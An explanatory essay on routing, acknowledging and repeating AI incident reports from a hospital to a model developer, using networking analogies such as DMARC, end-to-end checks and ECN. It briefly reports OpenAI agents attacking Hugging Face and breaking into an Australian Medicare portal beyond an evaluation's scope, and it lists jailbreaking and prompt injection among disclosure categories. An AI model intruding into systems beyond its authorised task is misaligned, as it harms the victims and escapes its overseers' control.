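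For F-17, the sensible choice is to relay the flag through the software company and send a copy to a coordinator if a suitable one exists. The copy also gives some protection against the flag being lost along the way. A victim in Hugging Face's position has no chain of contracts to relay a flag through, so it has a much stronger reason to use a coordinator.

A government could run a clearinghouse for incident reports. In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, Mehta (2026) proposes one that would sort reports by severity and pass them to expert groups with responses prepared in advance. The proposal covers only systems that AI companies use internally, so it would have applied to OpenAI's research model but would not apply to the hospital's assistant. Mehta suggests two US bodies for the role, the Bureau of Industry and Security and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but notes that neither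 has a mandate to require AI incident reports.

### Whether companies accept flags at all

Every route depends on the developer being willing to accept the flag. In *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) looked for public channels where outsiders could report security problems to 264 companies, drawn from lists of AI products published by Gartner, a market analysis firm. They found no channel at 96 companies (36%), and only 48 (18%) mentioned AI issues in their disclosure policies.

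Piao and colleagues sorted the companies into three groups. Proactive companies (16%) state which AI issues they accept or exclude, and most of them provide models. Silent companies (44%) take reports but do not mention AI, and many of them build applications on generative models. Restrictive companies (39%) either turn away AI reports or have no reporting channel.

Acceptance depends heavily on the kind of flaw. The table counts only policies that mention each kind.

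| Kind of flaw | Policies that accept it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 of 9 | 100% |
| Model extraction (copying a model by questioning it) | 9 of 10 | 90% |
| Data poisoning (corrupting the training data) | 6 of 7 | 86% |
| Prompt injection (planting instructions in what a model reads) | 10 of 14 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 of 22 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking (prompting a model to ignore its safeguards) | 3 of 11 | 27% |
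| Hallucination (stating falsehoods as fact) | 1 of 7 | 14% |

A wrong dose is a hallucination, a harmful output or both, so F-17 falls into the categories that companies most often exclude. Their reasons include a lack of demonstrable impact, outputs that nobody can reproduce consistently, and the view that the model is behaving as expected. Amazon, for instance, said that some of these issues have "no clear application security impact". A security team can reasonably use that test to decide which discoveries to pay for, but it is a poor basis for deciding whether to hear about an injured patient. Piao and colleagues compared the policies with cases in the AI Incident Database and found that most real incidents concerned unsafe content, while vendors concentrated on technical weaknesses.

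In these results, only 8% of model providers had no reporting channel, compared with 68% of companies selling data science and machine learning platforms. The hospital's software company probably belongs with the application builders, many of which said nothing about AI. A relayed flag may therefore be more likely to be lost at the first company it reaches than at the model developer.

These findings call for some caution. The shares for individual flaws depend on very few policies, and Piao and colleagues give slightly different figures for two of them elsewhere in the paper (17% for hallucination and 42% for harmful output). They studied public channels for security researchers, whereas the hospital is a paying customer with a support contract. Eight companies that kept AI issues out of their formal programmes still offered another way to report them. The policies were also changing quickly,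 with more than 15 companies updating their AI rules in the first eight months of 2025.

### How email returns complaints to the sender

Email providers have dealt with a similar addressing problem for years. When someone marks a message as spam, the mailbox provider can send a complaint to the organisation responsible for the message, if that organisation has signed up to receive complaints. Complaints in the standard Abuse Reporting Format contain a short explanation for people, a few fields that software can read, and a copy of the message or its headers.

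A second system, DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance), reports totals. The owner of an internet domain publishes a record stating what mailbox providers should do with messages that fail authentication, and where to send reports. Participating providers then send summaries, usually daily, of how many messages carried that domain in the sender address, which servers sent them and how many passed the checks. The owner can use these summaries to detect strangers sending mail in its name.

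A mailbox provider can report a problem without knowing anyone at the sending company, because it can look up the address under the name on the message. A similar system for AI would let an integrator look up where to send F-17. The developer could also receive daily counts of complaints from every service that runs its model, including services it does not know about.

This works only if recipients can trust the name on the message. Email uses a cryptographic signature (DKIM) and a published list of servers allowed to send for a domain (SPF). AI answers normally carry neither. Flores (2026), in *The AIRP Provenance Seal and Serving Register*, proposes equivalents for them:

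1. A company running a model attaches a signed seal to each answer. The seal contains the company's identity, the model's name, the time and a random identifier chosen by whoever sent the request.
2. A public register lists the web addresses from which the company may serve its models, the models themselves and the keys for checking its seals.
3. The company declares whether it seals every answer. If it does, the recipient treats an answer without a seal as a failure.

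A seal could supply the model version that the hospital lacks. Flores recommends that companies name a fixed version of the weights in the seal, rather than a general label that they later move to new weights. F-17 began with that kind of update. The random identifier would also help the software company and the cloud platform find the same exchange in their logs, if they kept any.

The design has several gaps when used for flags. The software company makes the request, so it receives the seal, and the hospital can check the seal only if the software company passes on the answer unaltered. The seal identifies the company that runs the model, here the cloud platform, so the hospital has to work out the developer from the model's name. A valid seal also doesn't prove that the named model produced the answer. A company could substitute a cheaper model and sign a false model name, although the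 customer would then have signed evidence of the lie.

Flores borrows DMARC's published policy but not its reporting. The most important omission is an address for complaints, which none of the five entries in the draft's domain record provides. A later version could easily add one, because Flores requires software to ignore entries it doesn't recognise.

AIRP is an individual Internet-Draft, a document anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. The IETF has not endorsed it, and it expires on 8 February 2027 unless Flores renews or replaces it. The IETF's page for its predecessor, Flores's *The AIDP Provenance Seal and Serving Register* (2026), shows that no IETF group had adopted that version. Flores also has a commercial interest, since he disclosed to the IETF (2026) that he holds or has applied for a patent relating to that earlier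 version.

Adoption would be the harder part. In CircleID's *AI Duties Are Being Written but the Protocol Layer Is Missing*, Flores argues that email authentication spread because a few large mailbox providers required it from anyone who wanted to reach their users. He suggests that governments could do the same by buying AI services only from companies that follow such a protocol. A hospital system with enough purchasing power could demand the same of its software suppliers and also ask for a return address.

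### Open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model may have no account, contract or log that connects it to the people using the model. In Hugging Face's own investigation, for example, staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, whose safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. They then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on the company's own machines, so none of the attacker's data or the stolen credentials left the company. If GLM-5.2 had made a dangerous mistake in that work, its developer would have learned of it only if Hugging Face had chosen to report it.

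A company that runs an open-weight model itself can keep complete logs and identify the version by computing a digital fingerprint of the weight files. Finding the right recipient is harder, because anyone may have fine-tuned the weights and republished them under a new name. A deployer should send the flag to both the original developer and whoever last modified the model, since either could have introduced the fault.

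It is also worth telling the hub that distributes the weights, as the proposed Disclosure Coordination Center would. A hub can put a warning on the model's page, where people will see it before they download the model. This may protect more patients than telling the developer, who can't withdraw the copies already in use.

The right developer is hardest to identify when an attacker runs an open-weight model on private servers. OpenAI could link its agents to Hugging Face because it was running them and had their files. If the agents had used downloaded weights on someone else's machines, the model's developer would have had no alert on 19 July and no credentials to compare. Hugging Face would have had to identify the model from its behaviour alone.

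An open-weight model could make reporting simpler for the hospital. If the software company had downloaded the weights, fine-tuned them and run them on its own servers, it could retrain the model itself, so the first recipient of F-17 would be able to correct the fault.

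## Acknowledgement: what a confirmed receipt proves

Suppose the hospital sends F-17 to its software company and gets a reply the same afternoon thanking it for the report. Whether the safety officer can conclude that the developer now knows about the wrong dose depends on who wrote the reply and how far the flag had been passed on by then.

### Four levels of acknowledgement

An acknowledgement from the developer can confirm any of four stages.

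| Level | What the developer confirms | What the hospital still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Delivered | Its system has F-17 | Whether anyone will read it |
| Accepted for review | F-17 is in scope, and a particular team has it | Whether the team will find a fault in the model |
| Assessed | The team has examined the evidence and reached a conclusion | Whether anything will change |
| Acted on | The developer has taken a stated step, such as releasing a corrected version | Whether the hospital's own product uses that version |

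A refusal is useful too. If the developer replies that wrong doses are out of scope, the hospital can stop waiting and try a coordinator.

Days can pass between one level and the next. In September 2026 a warning went in the opposite direction, from OpenAI to Services Australia, the government agency responsible for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. An OpenAI agent had broken into a Medicare statistics portal in June. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives the sequence, based on emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament:

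- **Thursday 10 September, 2.42am:** OpenAI emails a mailbox that the agency keeps for security tip-offs from the public.
- **Friday 11 September, 2.12pm:** Staff find the email during a daily sweep of the mailbox and begin to triage it.
- **Tuesday 15 September:** Staff confirm that the vulnerability exists.
- **The same day, 6pm:** The agency takes the portal offline.

An automatic reply on Thursday morning would have accurately confirmed receipt, but nobody looked at the email for another day and a half. Silence wasn't a reliable sign of inaction either. The timeline shows no contact with OpenAI until an Australian intelligence agency got in touch on 16 September, and the portal was already offline by then.

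Hospital staff who report safety events want to hear about much the same stages. Respondents in *Identifying barriers and benefits of patient safety event reporting toward user-centered design* mentioned wanting to know whether the manager had received the report, who was reviewing it, whether an investigation was under way and what action had followed. Ten of the 16 had received no feedback on their own cases or couldn't remember any. The sample is small, but they reported within their own institutions, where feedback should be easier than across three companies.

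A lack of feedback can also discourage later reports. In *Challenges and dynamics in reporting medical device incidents*, an interview study, a hospital risk manager said staff may become less inclined to report if they don't see what happens to their reports.

### A receipt from the wrong company

The software company can't repair the model, so it opens a support case with its cloud platform. Within a minute, the platform's support system sends an automatic reply with a case number, confirming receipt of a report about the model. The software company forwards the reply to the hospital. The reply shows only that the platform's support system has flag F-17. Nobody at the developer has seen the flag, and perhaps nobody at the platform has either. But the safety officer could easily mistake the reply for the developer's answer, because it mentions the developer's model by name.

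Even a reply from a human reviewer might not come from the developer. AWS now treats the Bedrock setting for sharing customers' data with developers as obsolete. Some developers, including Anthropic for Claude Fable 5, require human review of prompts and answers as a condition of access to their models, but AWS does that review itself and does not pass the content on. A platform could therefore truthfully tell the hospital that the platform's reviewers had looked at a conversation, even if the developer knew nothing about it.

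A receipt from the developer can also mislead if the flag went to the wrong department. Under OpenAI's *CVE assignment policy*, which covers technical security flaws, the company aims to acknowledge reports within three business days and assesses them separately afterwards. The policy excludes hallucinations and other problems with a model's behaviour, for which OpenAI has other channels. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* likewise excludes problems with the content of prompts and responses. It directs safety concerns to a separate email address and asks for enough detail to reproduce them, which the hospital may not have without the software company's help. If F-17 went to a security team, the hospital might get a prompt receipt followed by a rejection, so it shouldn't treat the flag as accepted until the developer confirms it is in scope.

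### The end-to-end argument

Network engineers had the same difficulty with receipts. In *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (1984), Saltzer, Reed and Clark argued that some functions work completely and correctly only with the help of the applications at the two ends of a connection. An incomplete version of such a function inside the network may improve performance, but it can't replace the check at the ends.

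"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" uses as its main example a program that copies a file from computer A to computer B. Computer A reads the file from its disk and splits it into packets, the network carries the packets, and computer B reassembles them and writes the file to its own disk. A disk might return bad data, software might garble the file while copying it, the network might drop a packet, or either computer might crash. A perfectly reliable network would prevent only the network's own errors.

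The remedy is for computer B to read the finished file back from its disk, calculate a checksum (a short number derived from the contents) and send it to computer A, which compares it with the checksum of the original. If they match, the transfer is complete. Otherwise computer A starts again. The comparison catches errors wherever they occurred.

Saltzer and colleagues describe what happened at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) when programmers relied on the network instead. The programmers assumed that transfers were reliable because the network verified a checksum on every hop between gateways, the machines that linked its parts. But nothing protected the data inside a gateway. One faulty gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes, and over time it corrupted source files of an operating system, which their owners had to repair by hand from old listings.

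F-17 could be damaged in a similar way inside a company. An employee might retype it into a new form as "customer reports answer quality issue", and every later handover would repeat that sentence. Each company could truthfully confirm that it had passed on what it received. The developer's acknowledgement should therefore include a fingerprint, calculated like a checksum, of the fields that the hospital wrote, so that the hospital can detect the change by checking the fingerprint against its own copy. If the software company adds the model version in a separate field, the fingerprint still matches.

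The argument also applies to delivery receipts. The ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet, sent back a receipt whenever it delivered a message, but these receipts were never very helpful to applications. The useful information was whether the receiving computer had acted on the message, which only the application there could report. In the hospital's case, only the developer can confirm that it has the flag and say what it has done about it. A receipt from the developer's mail server would not show that the team responsible for the model has seen F-17.

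A cloud platform could instead promise that any flag it accepts will lead to action. Saltzer and colleagues recognise that a receiving computer can take on this kind of responsibility, which sometimes makes a separate confirmation unnecessary, but the sender may still need one if the application can fail or refuse. Developers do refuse reports about wrong answers, so the platform couldn't keep this promise by itself.

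### Why the developer must sign the acknowledgement

A relayed acknowledgement reaches the hospital through the same companies that carried the flag. An employee at the software company could mistake the platform's automatic reply for the developer's and write "the developer has confirmed receipt." A digital signature would guard against this. The developer signs the acknowledgement with a private key that nobody else holds, and the hospital checks the signature with the matching public key. The hospital should get the public key from the developer's website, since an intermediary could supply a false one.

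The signed text has to include F-17's identifier. Otherwise someone could attach a genuine acknowledgement of last month's flag to F-17, and the signature would still be valid. For the same reason, the text should include the level of acknowledgement, the time and the fingerprint of the hospital's fields.

Developers already have some of the tools to sign acknowledgements. OpenAI, for example, has published a signed file that lists its contacts for security reports and links to a public key. Developers would still have to sign each acknowledgement, which software could do automatically for deliveries. But an automatic signature shows only that the developer's system has the flag. For the other three levels, a staff member should have to approve the acknowledgement before the system signs it.

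### Timeouts, retries and duplicates

An intermediary can't forge a signed acknowledgement, but it can lose one. The hospital then hears nothing, exactly as if the flag itself had gone missing, and it has to decide when to try again. An ECN receiver keeps repeating its signal until the sender responds, whereas the simpler method here uses a timer:

1. The hospital sends F-17, keeps a copy and starts the timer.
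2. If a valid acknowledgement of F-17 arrives in time, the hospital stops resending and sets a new deadline for the next level.
3. If the time runs out, the hospital sends the same flag again with the same identifier.
4. The developer looks up the identifier. If F-17 is new, it opens a case. If it already has F-17, it opens no second case but sends the acknowledgement again, because the first may not have arrived.
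5. After a set number of attempts, the hospital tries another route, such as writing directly to the developer or to a coordinator.

The fourth step depends on the hospital's identifier reaching the developer. Saltzer and colleagues point out that a network can't remove duplicates that an application creates by retrying, because each retry looks like a new message. The software company's support system might give each copy of F-17 a new case number. If the developer received only those numbers, it would count one patient as three.

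Flags from ten hospitals about the same fault would have ten identifiers, so the developer would keep them all. An update also needs a version number. If the patient's condition worsens, the hospital should send version 2 of F-17, or the developer may discard the update as a duplicate. SWALLOW, a data storage system that Saltzer and colleagues describe, also used an identifier and a version to recognise repeated requests to write data.

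How long to wait for acceptance depends on the danger. OpenAI's three-day target for security reports is a reasonable starting point. HiddenLayer, an AI security company, waits 15 days before treating a software vendor as non-responsive, according to its *Responsible disclosure policy*. That is too long when an assistant may be giving patients wrong doses every day. The evidence could also be deleted in the meantime. AWS keeps prompts and answers for up to 30 days for the models that require human review, so two 15-day waits would use up the whole period.

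### How much repetition helps

With the invented figures used earlier, three handovers that each succeed 90% of the time deliver 72.9% of flags on one attempt. Repeating the flag makes delivery much more likely:

- Three attempts all fail: (1 − 0.729)³ ≈ 2%
- At least one of three attempts succeeds: about 98%

The acknowledgement also has to get back to the hospital. If it crosses the same three handovers with the same chance of success, and the developer answers every copy it receives, a single attempt produces an acknowledgement only 53% of the time (0.729 × 0.729). After three attempts, the hospital has a 90% chance of having received at least one. The hospital hears nothing in the other 10% of cases, but the developer has the flag in about four out of five of them. The developer could avoid most of these missing acknowledgements by sending them straight to the contact address in the flag.

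These figures assume that the attempts are independent, so a failure on Monday doesn't make a failure on Tuesday more likely. That may be true of a brief mail outage. But if an intermediary systematically removes flags about medical advice, it will remove every copy. If all the losses were of that kind, three attempts would deliver no more than the original 72.9%. Saltzer and colleagues would treat two or more failures of the same file transfer as a sign that part of the system needs repair. Likewise, a second unanswered attempt should prompt the hospital to try another route.

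Intermediaries can also retry their own handovers. If each handover gets up to three independent attempts, it succeeds 99.9% of the time, and about 99.7% of flags reach the developer. With the cloud platform's automatic receipt, the software company knows when it can stop resending. The hospital would rarely have to start again but would still need the developer's acknowledgement to detect a flag that someone had garbled along the way.

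### The two generals problem

No number of acknowledgements can remove all uncertainty between the hospital and the developer. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) analyses a well-known puzzle about this problem. Two generals are camped on separate hills with the enemy in the valley between them. They will win if they attack together, but either will lose by attacking alone, so neither will attack unless sure the other will too. They can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture.

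The first general sends the message "Let's attack at dawn." The second receives it and replies, but doesn't know whether the reply has arrived. The first could confirm the reply, but then wouldn't know whether the confirmation had arrived.

Adding more messages doesn't help. Suppose some exchange did guarantee a joint attack, and take the shortest one that works. The general who sent the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the two must attack together, the other general must attack even if the message never arrives. The exchange would therefore work without its last message, which contradicts the assumption that it was the shortest. The generals can't manage with no messages at all either, because the second general would never have heard of the plan.

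The generals lack what Halpern and Moses call common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Each message that arrives adds at most one level to this series. Halpern and Moses prove that communication can't create common knowledge when delivery isn't guaranteed.

The hospital is in an easier position because it can switch the assistant off on its own. Moses (2016) explains in *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action* that if a condition is necessary for an action, the agent must know that the condition holds before acting. For example, a cash machine that may pay only customers with enough money must refuse even a wealthy customer when it can't reach the bank to check the balance. Simultaneous actions require more, because the agents must have common knowledge of the conditions.

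The nurse has already established that the assistant gave a dangerous dose, so the hospital can suspend it without finding out whether the developer knows. Services Australia acted on the same principle when it took its portal offline before the first recorded contact with OpenAI. EU law also has a rule for deployers that can't reach the provider.

Switching the assistant back on requires more knowledge, because a correction has to come first. Moses shows that when actions must happen in a set order, whoever acts later must know that the earlier action has happened. A signed acknowledgement that identifies the corrected version would provide most of that knowledge, and the software company could confirm that its product now uses that version. The developer can repair the model without knowing whether its acknowledgement arrived. If the acknowledgement gets lost, the hospital sends F-17 again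 and the developer answers again.

Suspending the assistant takes away a service that may be helping the hospital's patients and does nothing for patients elsewhere, so the hospital has good reason to keep trying to reach the developer.

Some responses involve several companies acting together, such as publishing warnings about a flaw that their models share. Halpern and Moses show that weaker forms of common knowledge are often attainable, and that they are enough for parties to act within a limited time of one another. Publishing the warnings a few hours apart would usually do little harm.

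### Could acknowledgements create legal risk?

A developer's lawyers may advise against sending acknowledgements, because a signed and dated receipt is evidence of what the company knew and when. If another patient took a wrong dose the following week, that patient's lawyers could use the receipt to argue that the developer had been warned. A cautious company might therefore send nothing, or only automatic receipts.

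The Medicare incident gives this concern some support. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, OpenAI told the Australian government that it had spotted the activity in August, but it did not notify the government until 10 September. The company said it had spent the time validating and investigating the facts. The prime minister criticised the delay, and a government task force is considering whether anyone committed a criminal offence. The date OpenAI learned of the breach was therefore central to the complaint. But the evidence is indirect, because OpenAI was giving a warning rather than acknowledging one, and the suspected offence appears to be the intrusion rather than the delay.

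Staying silent wouldn't necessarily protect the developer. The documents released in Australia showed almost to the minute when Services Australia's staff found OpenAI's email, and a developer's internal records could likewise show when its staff found F-17. The developer can also confirm that it has accepted F-17 for review without conceding that its model caused the error or that the error harmed anyone. The legal concern is more serious for an assessment, which might have to state that the model was at fault.

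A reporter can also set a deadline for a response and act if it passes. HiddenLayer publishes the details of a vulnerability after 45 days if the software vendor doesn't respond. AI developers set similar deadlines when they find flaws in other people's software. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* sets targets of 30 days for sharing details of the most serious flaws and 45 days for the rest, with exceptions for compelling security reasons. A hospital has to be more careful about publishing, because its evidence concerns a patient, but it could tell the developer that it will take F-17 to a coordinator or a regulator if no acknowledgement arrives by a certain date.

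OpenAI's three-day target suggests that legal risk doesn't stop a large developer from promising to confirm receipt, at least for reports of security flaws. Developers will probably be more reluctant to share their assessments. The hospital could manage without a detailed explanation of the fault, but it needs to know when a corrected version is available. The developer can announce that version without admitting liability for the old one.

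## Echo: repeating a flag until the developer responds

A developer can acknowledge F-17 and forget about it within days. With the timer method, the hospital stops resending the flag once it receives a valid acknowledgement. After that, only a deadline in the safety officer's diary prompts the hospital to follow up. Under ECN's stricter rule, the receiver repeats its warning until the sender signals that it has slowed down.

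### How ECN works

A computer sending data over TCP, the protocol that makes sure everything arrives, has to find out by trial how fast the network can carry it. Without Explicit Congestion Notification (ECN), the sender speeds up until a router drops a packet, then treats the loss as a sign of congestion and slows down. A router can detect congestion before it runs out of room by tracking the average length of its queue, but without ECN it can signal this only by dropping packets early.

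Ramakrishnan, Floyd and Black (2001), in *The Addition of Explicit Congestion Notification (ECN) to IP*, gave routers a way to mark a packet instead of dropping it. The standard, also known as RFC 3168, works as follows:

1. When two computers connect, each tells the other that it supports ECN. The sender then sets a two-bit field in its data packets to show routers that they may mark them.
2. A router that would otherwise have dropped a packet to signal congestion sets both bits to 1 and forwards it. Routers further along leave the mark alone.
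3. The receiver sets a one-bit flag called ECN-Echo in its next acknowledgement to the sender.
4. The sender halves its congestion window, which is the amount of data it may have in transit at once.
5. The sender sets another one-bit flag, Congestion Window Reduced (CWR), in the next packet of new data.
6. The receiver sees CWR and stops setting ECN-Echo. If another marked packet arrives, it starts again.

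### Why the receiver keeps repeating

TCP resends lost data but doesn't detect every lost acknowledgement. If the receiver set ECN-Echo in only one acknowledgement and it were lost, the sender would not slow down. The receiver therefore sets the flag in every acknowledgement until CWR arrives, so only one of them has to reach the sender.

The sender reduces its window at most once per round trip, so repeated echoes of the same congestion don't reduce it further. A round trip is the time a packet takes to reach the receiver plus the time the reply takes to come back.

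CWR can also be lost. It travels on a packet of new data, so TCP detects the loss. The sender treats the loss as further congestion, slows down again and sets CWR on another new packet. The receiver keeps echoing in the meantime.

The original mark has similar protection. If one router marks a packet and a later one drops it, the receiver never sees the mark, but the sender notices the missing packet and slows down at least as much. Ramakrishnan and colleagues therefore say that senders must not allow marks on packets whose loss might go unnoticed, such as acknowledgements that carry no data. The protection fails if a router erases the mark and still forwards the packet.

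A sender also sets CWR when it reduces its window for other reasons, such as a lost packet, so CWR doesn't prove that the echo arrived. This ambiguity does little harm on the internet, because any reduction relieves congestion. But a developer might release a new model version for reasons unrelated to doses, and the hospital could mistake it for a correction, so the developer's response to F-17 has to name F-17.

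### Counting marks with AccECN

A one-bit echo shows the sender that congestion occurred but not how much there was. While the receiver is repeating ECN-Echo, further marks change nothing, so the sender can detect at most one mark per round trip. Some newer methods, including DCTCP for data centres, adjust the sending rate to the extent of the congestion and need a count of the marks.

Briscoe, Kühlewind and Scheffenegger (2026) replaced the single bit with a running count in *More Accurate Explicit Congestion Notification (AccECN) Feedback in TCP*, an extension the IETF published as a Proposed Standard in April 2026. Each acknowledgement uses three bits to carry the number of marked packets received so far, so the count goes back to 0 after 7.

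Suppose the sender last received a count of 2, the next three acknowledgements are lost, and the fourth carries a count of 6. The sender can infer four new marks without a retransmission. Briscoe and colleagues explain that random losses delay the information but don't remove it. The receiver always repeats its latest count, so it needs no confirmation, and AccECN no longer uses CWR.

A three-bit counter wraps around every eight marks, so if a long run of acknowledgements is lost, a change from 2 to 6 could mean twelve new marks instead of four. An optional field with much larger counters almost eliminates this problem, but equipment along the path may remove the field. The sender then has to interpret the three-bit counter cautiously.

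A running count would help the software company, which has many customers. A daily message reporting "14 wrong-dose flags since the update" would show the developer how far the fault had spread, and receiving the message twice wouldn't double the count. But a count can't show which flags the developer has answered, and AccECN leaves the sender's response to other standards. F-17 therefore still needs its own echo, which can include the count.

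### ECN roles in the hospital example

It is unclear whether anyone has published a design that applies ECN to AI incidents, so the following mapping is only an illustration.

| ECN | Hospital example |
|---|---|
| The sender, which can slow down | The developer, which can correct the model |
| Data packets | The model's answers |
| The router that marks a packet | The nurse who recognises the wrong dose |
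| The receiver that echoes the mark | The safety officer who repeats F-17 |
| Acknowledgements carrying ECN-Echo | Later API calls or scheduled messages carrying F-17 |
| Halving the congestion window | A rollback, a restriction or a corrected version |
| CWR | A signed response that names F-17 |

The nurse isn't much like a router, because she receives the answer and recognises the error only by comparing it with the discharge plan. A detector at the software company would be more like one, since it could mark a suspicious answer on its way to the hospital.

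The return path differs more. An ECN receiver sends its echo over a connection it shares with the sender, and equipment in between is supposed to forward the echo unchanged. The hospital shares no connection with the developer. Its API calls (requests from one company's software to another's) end at the software company, which makes new calls to the cloud platform, so the software company has to copy F-17 from one call to the next. On a platform like Bedrock, where the developer normally can't see customers' requests, the platform also has to collect the flags and send them to the developer separately.

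ECN also depends on continuing traffic, because Ramakrishnan and colleagues designed it for connections that are still sending data when the feedback arrives. The hospital may have suspended the assistant, and a suspended assistant makes no API calls that could carry F-17. The hospital therefore needs a scheduled message that goes out whether or not the assistant is running.

### F-17, message by message

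In this invented example, the hospital has suspended the assistant and sends a list of its open flags each morning. The software company copies the flags onto the API calls it makes for its other customers, and the platform forwards them to the developer once a day. The developer sends its signed responses back through the same companies.

| Day | Message | What happens | What the hospital knows |
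|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The hospital sends F-17 | A fault at the software company deletes it | Nothing |
| 2 | The hospital repeats F-17 | The software company adds the model version, and the developer receives the flag and opens a case | Nothing |
| 2 | The developer signs "F-17 accepted for review" | The platform fails to pass it on | Nothing |
| 3 | The hospital repeats F-17 | The developer recognises a duplicate, opens no second case and resends its response, which arrives | The developer is reviewing F-17 |
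| 4 and 6 | The hospital repeats F-17, now less often | The developer's software matches it to the open case | No change |
| 8 | The developer signs "F-17: dosing advice blocked" | It arrives | The fault remains, but the model no longer gives doses |
| 10 and 18 | The hospital repeats F-17 | The developer's software matches it to the open case | No change |
| 24 | The developer signs "F-17 corrected in version 2.1" | It arrives | A correction exists |
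| 26 | The software company confirms that the assistant uses version 2.1 | It arrives | The hospital clears F-17 |

As with the timer method, repeating F-17 on day 3 makes up for either a lost flag or a lost response. An ECN sender would have detected that its own confirmation was lost, but the developer in this example learns that its response was lost only because F-17 keeps arriving.

### What clears a flag

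Receipt shouldn't clear F-17, because receipt alone changes nothing for patients. Once the developer accepts the flag for review, the hospital has good reason to repeat it less often, but should keep sending it.

A decision not to act can clear the flag if the developer gives a checkable reason. For example, the developer might show that the model produced the correct dose and that the software company's added instructions changed it. The hospital would then send F-17 to the software company to correct. If the developer writes only that the model behaved as expected, the hospital should take the flag to a coordinator. Decisions not to act can be wrong. OpenAI's on-call staff advised against stopping the cybersecurity evaluation two weeks before its agents attacked Hugging Face. New evidence should therefore reopen a flag, just as a newly marked packet restarts an ECN echo.

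The third possibility is a correction. *Deployment corrections* (2023) divides the steps a developer can take into five kinds. The last column applies them to F-17.

| Kind of correction | Example | Effect on the dosing fault |
|---|---|---|
| User-based restriction | Blocking particular users | None, since the patient did nothing wrong |
| Access frequency limit | Capping the number of answers per hour | Fewer wrong doses, but the same share of answers |
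| Capability or feature restriction | Filtering the model's outputs | Could remove dosing intervals from answers |
| Use-case restriction | Prohibiting high-stakes uses | Could rule out advice on medicines, if software companies comply |
| Shutdown | Withdrawing the model from the market | Stops the fault and every useful answer |

Rolling back to the previous model version might be better than any of these, because the assistant gave the wrong dose two days after an update. This would help only if the older version handles doses correctly, which the developer can test.

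A developer may restrict a model months before it has a lasting fix. In a hypothetical case in *Deployment corrections*, a developer raises customers' hourly prompt limit, and people then use AI agents built on the model to destabilise a small country's government and hunt for computer-chip trade secrets. The developer restores the old limit, identifies the culprits and adds other controls, then lifts the limit several months later. If F-17 cleared permanently when the developer blocked dosing advice, nobody might check whether the model was safe when the block ended. The hospital should keep sending occasional reminders until the developer confirms a lasting correction.

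The developer in that case also exempts approved customers in critical services, such as emergency services and energy, from the restored limit. This is sensible when the danger comes from misuse, but exempting hospitals from the correction for F-17 would leave the fault in place where it does the most harm. The signed response should therefore state which products and platforms the correction covers.

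The fix for Anthropic's 2025 routing bug reached all of Amazon Bedrock two weeks after it first went out. A Bedrock customer that cleared its flag when the rollout began could have stopped repeating it before the fix covered its own requests.

*Deployment corrections* describes four stages of incident response: preparation, monitoring and analysis, execution, and follow-up. During execution the developer alerts its customers, but the hospital might never get that alert because it is the software company's customer rather than the developer's. In the hypothetical case, the developer had learned of the misuse from journalists. A flag that stays open until the developer answers it by name would help with both problems.

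### Would echoes flood the developer?

Suppose 200 hospitals each have one open flag about wrong doses, and each hospital's software attaches its flag to all 5,000 API calls it makes a day. If every company on the path passed on every copy, the developer would receive a million copies a day.

Repeating the echo adds almost nothing to Explicit Congestion Notification (ECN) traffic, because the echo is one bit in an acknowledgement the receiver was already sending. An incident flag with an identifier takes up more space, but software can discard exact repeats. If 200 separate flags generated a million copies, staff would only have to consider the 200.

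Grouping flags reduces the work further. The platform could send one daily message that describes the fault once and lists all 200 identifiers. The developer could open one case and answer every hospital with one signed response. Both messages have to include every identifier, because a hospital can't safely stop repeating its flag unless the flag's identifier appears in the response.

Once the developer accepts F-17, the hospital can also back off, lengthening the gap between repeats. If the gap starts at one day and doubles each time, reminders go out 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31 days after acceptance, which is five messages in a month instead of 31. Before acceptance, the hospital should keep repeating F-17 daily, because a lost flag needs to be replaced quickly. If it doubled the gap from the start and the first three copies were lost, the fourth would go out seven days after the first instead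 of three.

False flags are a more serious problem. If all of the roughly 1,000 false flags in the earlier detector example echoed, the developer would have to answer every one. *Deployment corrections* warned that developers could face too much data and would have to limit both false alarms and missed incidents. Grouping helps only when the false flags resemble one another. An automatic flag should therefore start echoing only after a person has checked it. F-17 could echo from the first day because the nurse had already checked it.

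### Where the analogy fails

A single ECN mark makes the sender halve its window, so the mark has to be reliable. Ramakrishnan and colleagues tell routers to use the average queue length and ignore brief peaks. They considered the congestion signals of two older network technologies, ATM and Frame Relay, too noisy for such a strong reaction. F-17 is good evidence of one wrong dose but weak evidence of how often the model makes that error. It should be enough to start a review, but a developer would want more evidence before withdrawing a model.

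ECN requires computers that support it to respond to an echo essentially as they would to a dropped packet, so that connections with and without ECN share the network fairly. AI developers have no agreed response to a flag about a wrong dose, and choosing one takes judgement. A developer could decide part of the response in advance, for example to block dosing advice for a day if three unrelated products send checked flags about wrong doses. *Deployment corrections* recommends setting thresholds beforehand and making such restrictions part of the contract with customers.

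Attackers could exploit an automatic response. In TCP, an attacker could forge marked packets to slow down someone else's connection, so Ramakrishnan and colleagues tell receivers to ignore marks on packets outside the range they currently expect. A developer could similarly ask the platform to check that each flag matches a real request, provided the platform still has the records. Mistakes would also do more harm than in TCP, where a sender that slows down unnecessarily soon speeds up again. Blocking a model's medical advice by mistake could interrupt services that many patients use.

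A round trip on the internet usually takes a fraction of a second, while F-17 took 26 days to clear in the invented sequence. Over that time, staff change shifts or jobs and the platform's records may approach their deletion date, so the developer should secure the evidence when it accepts the flag.

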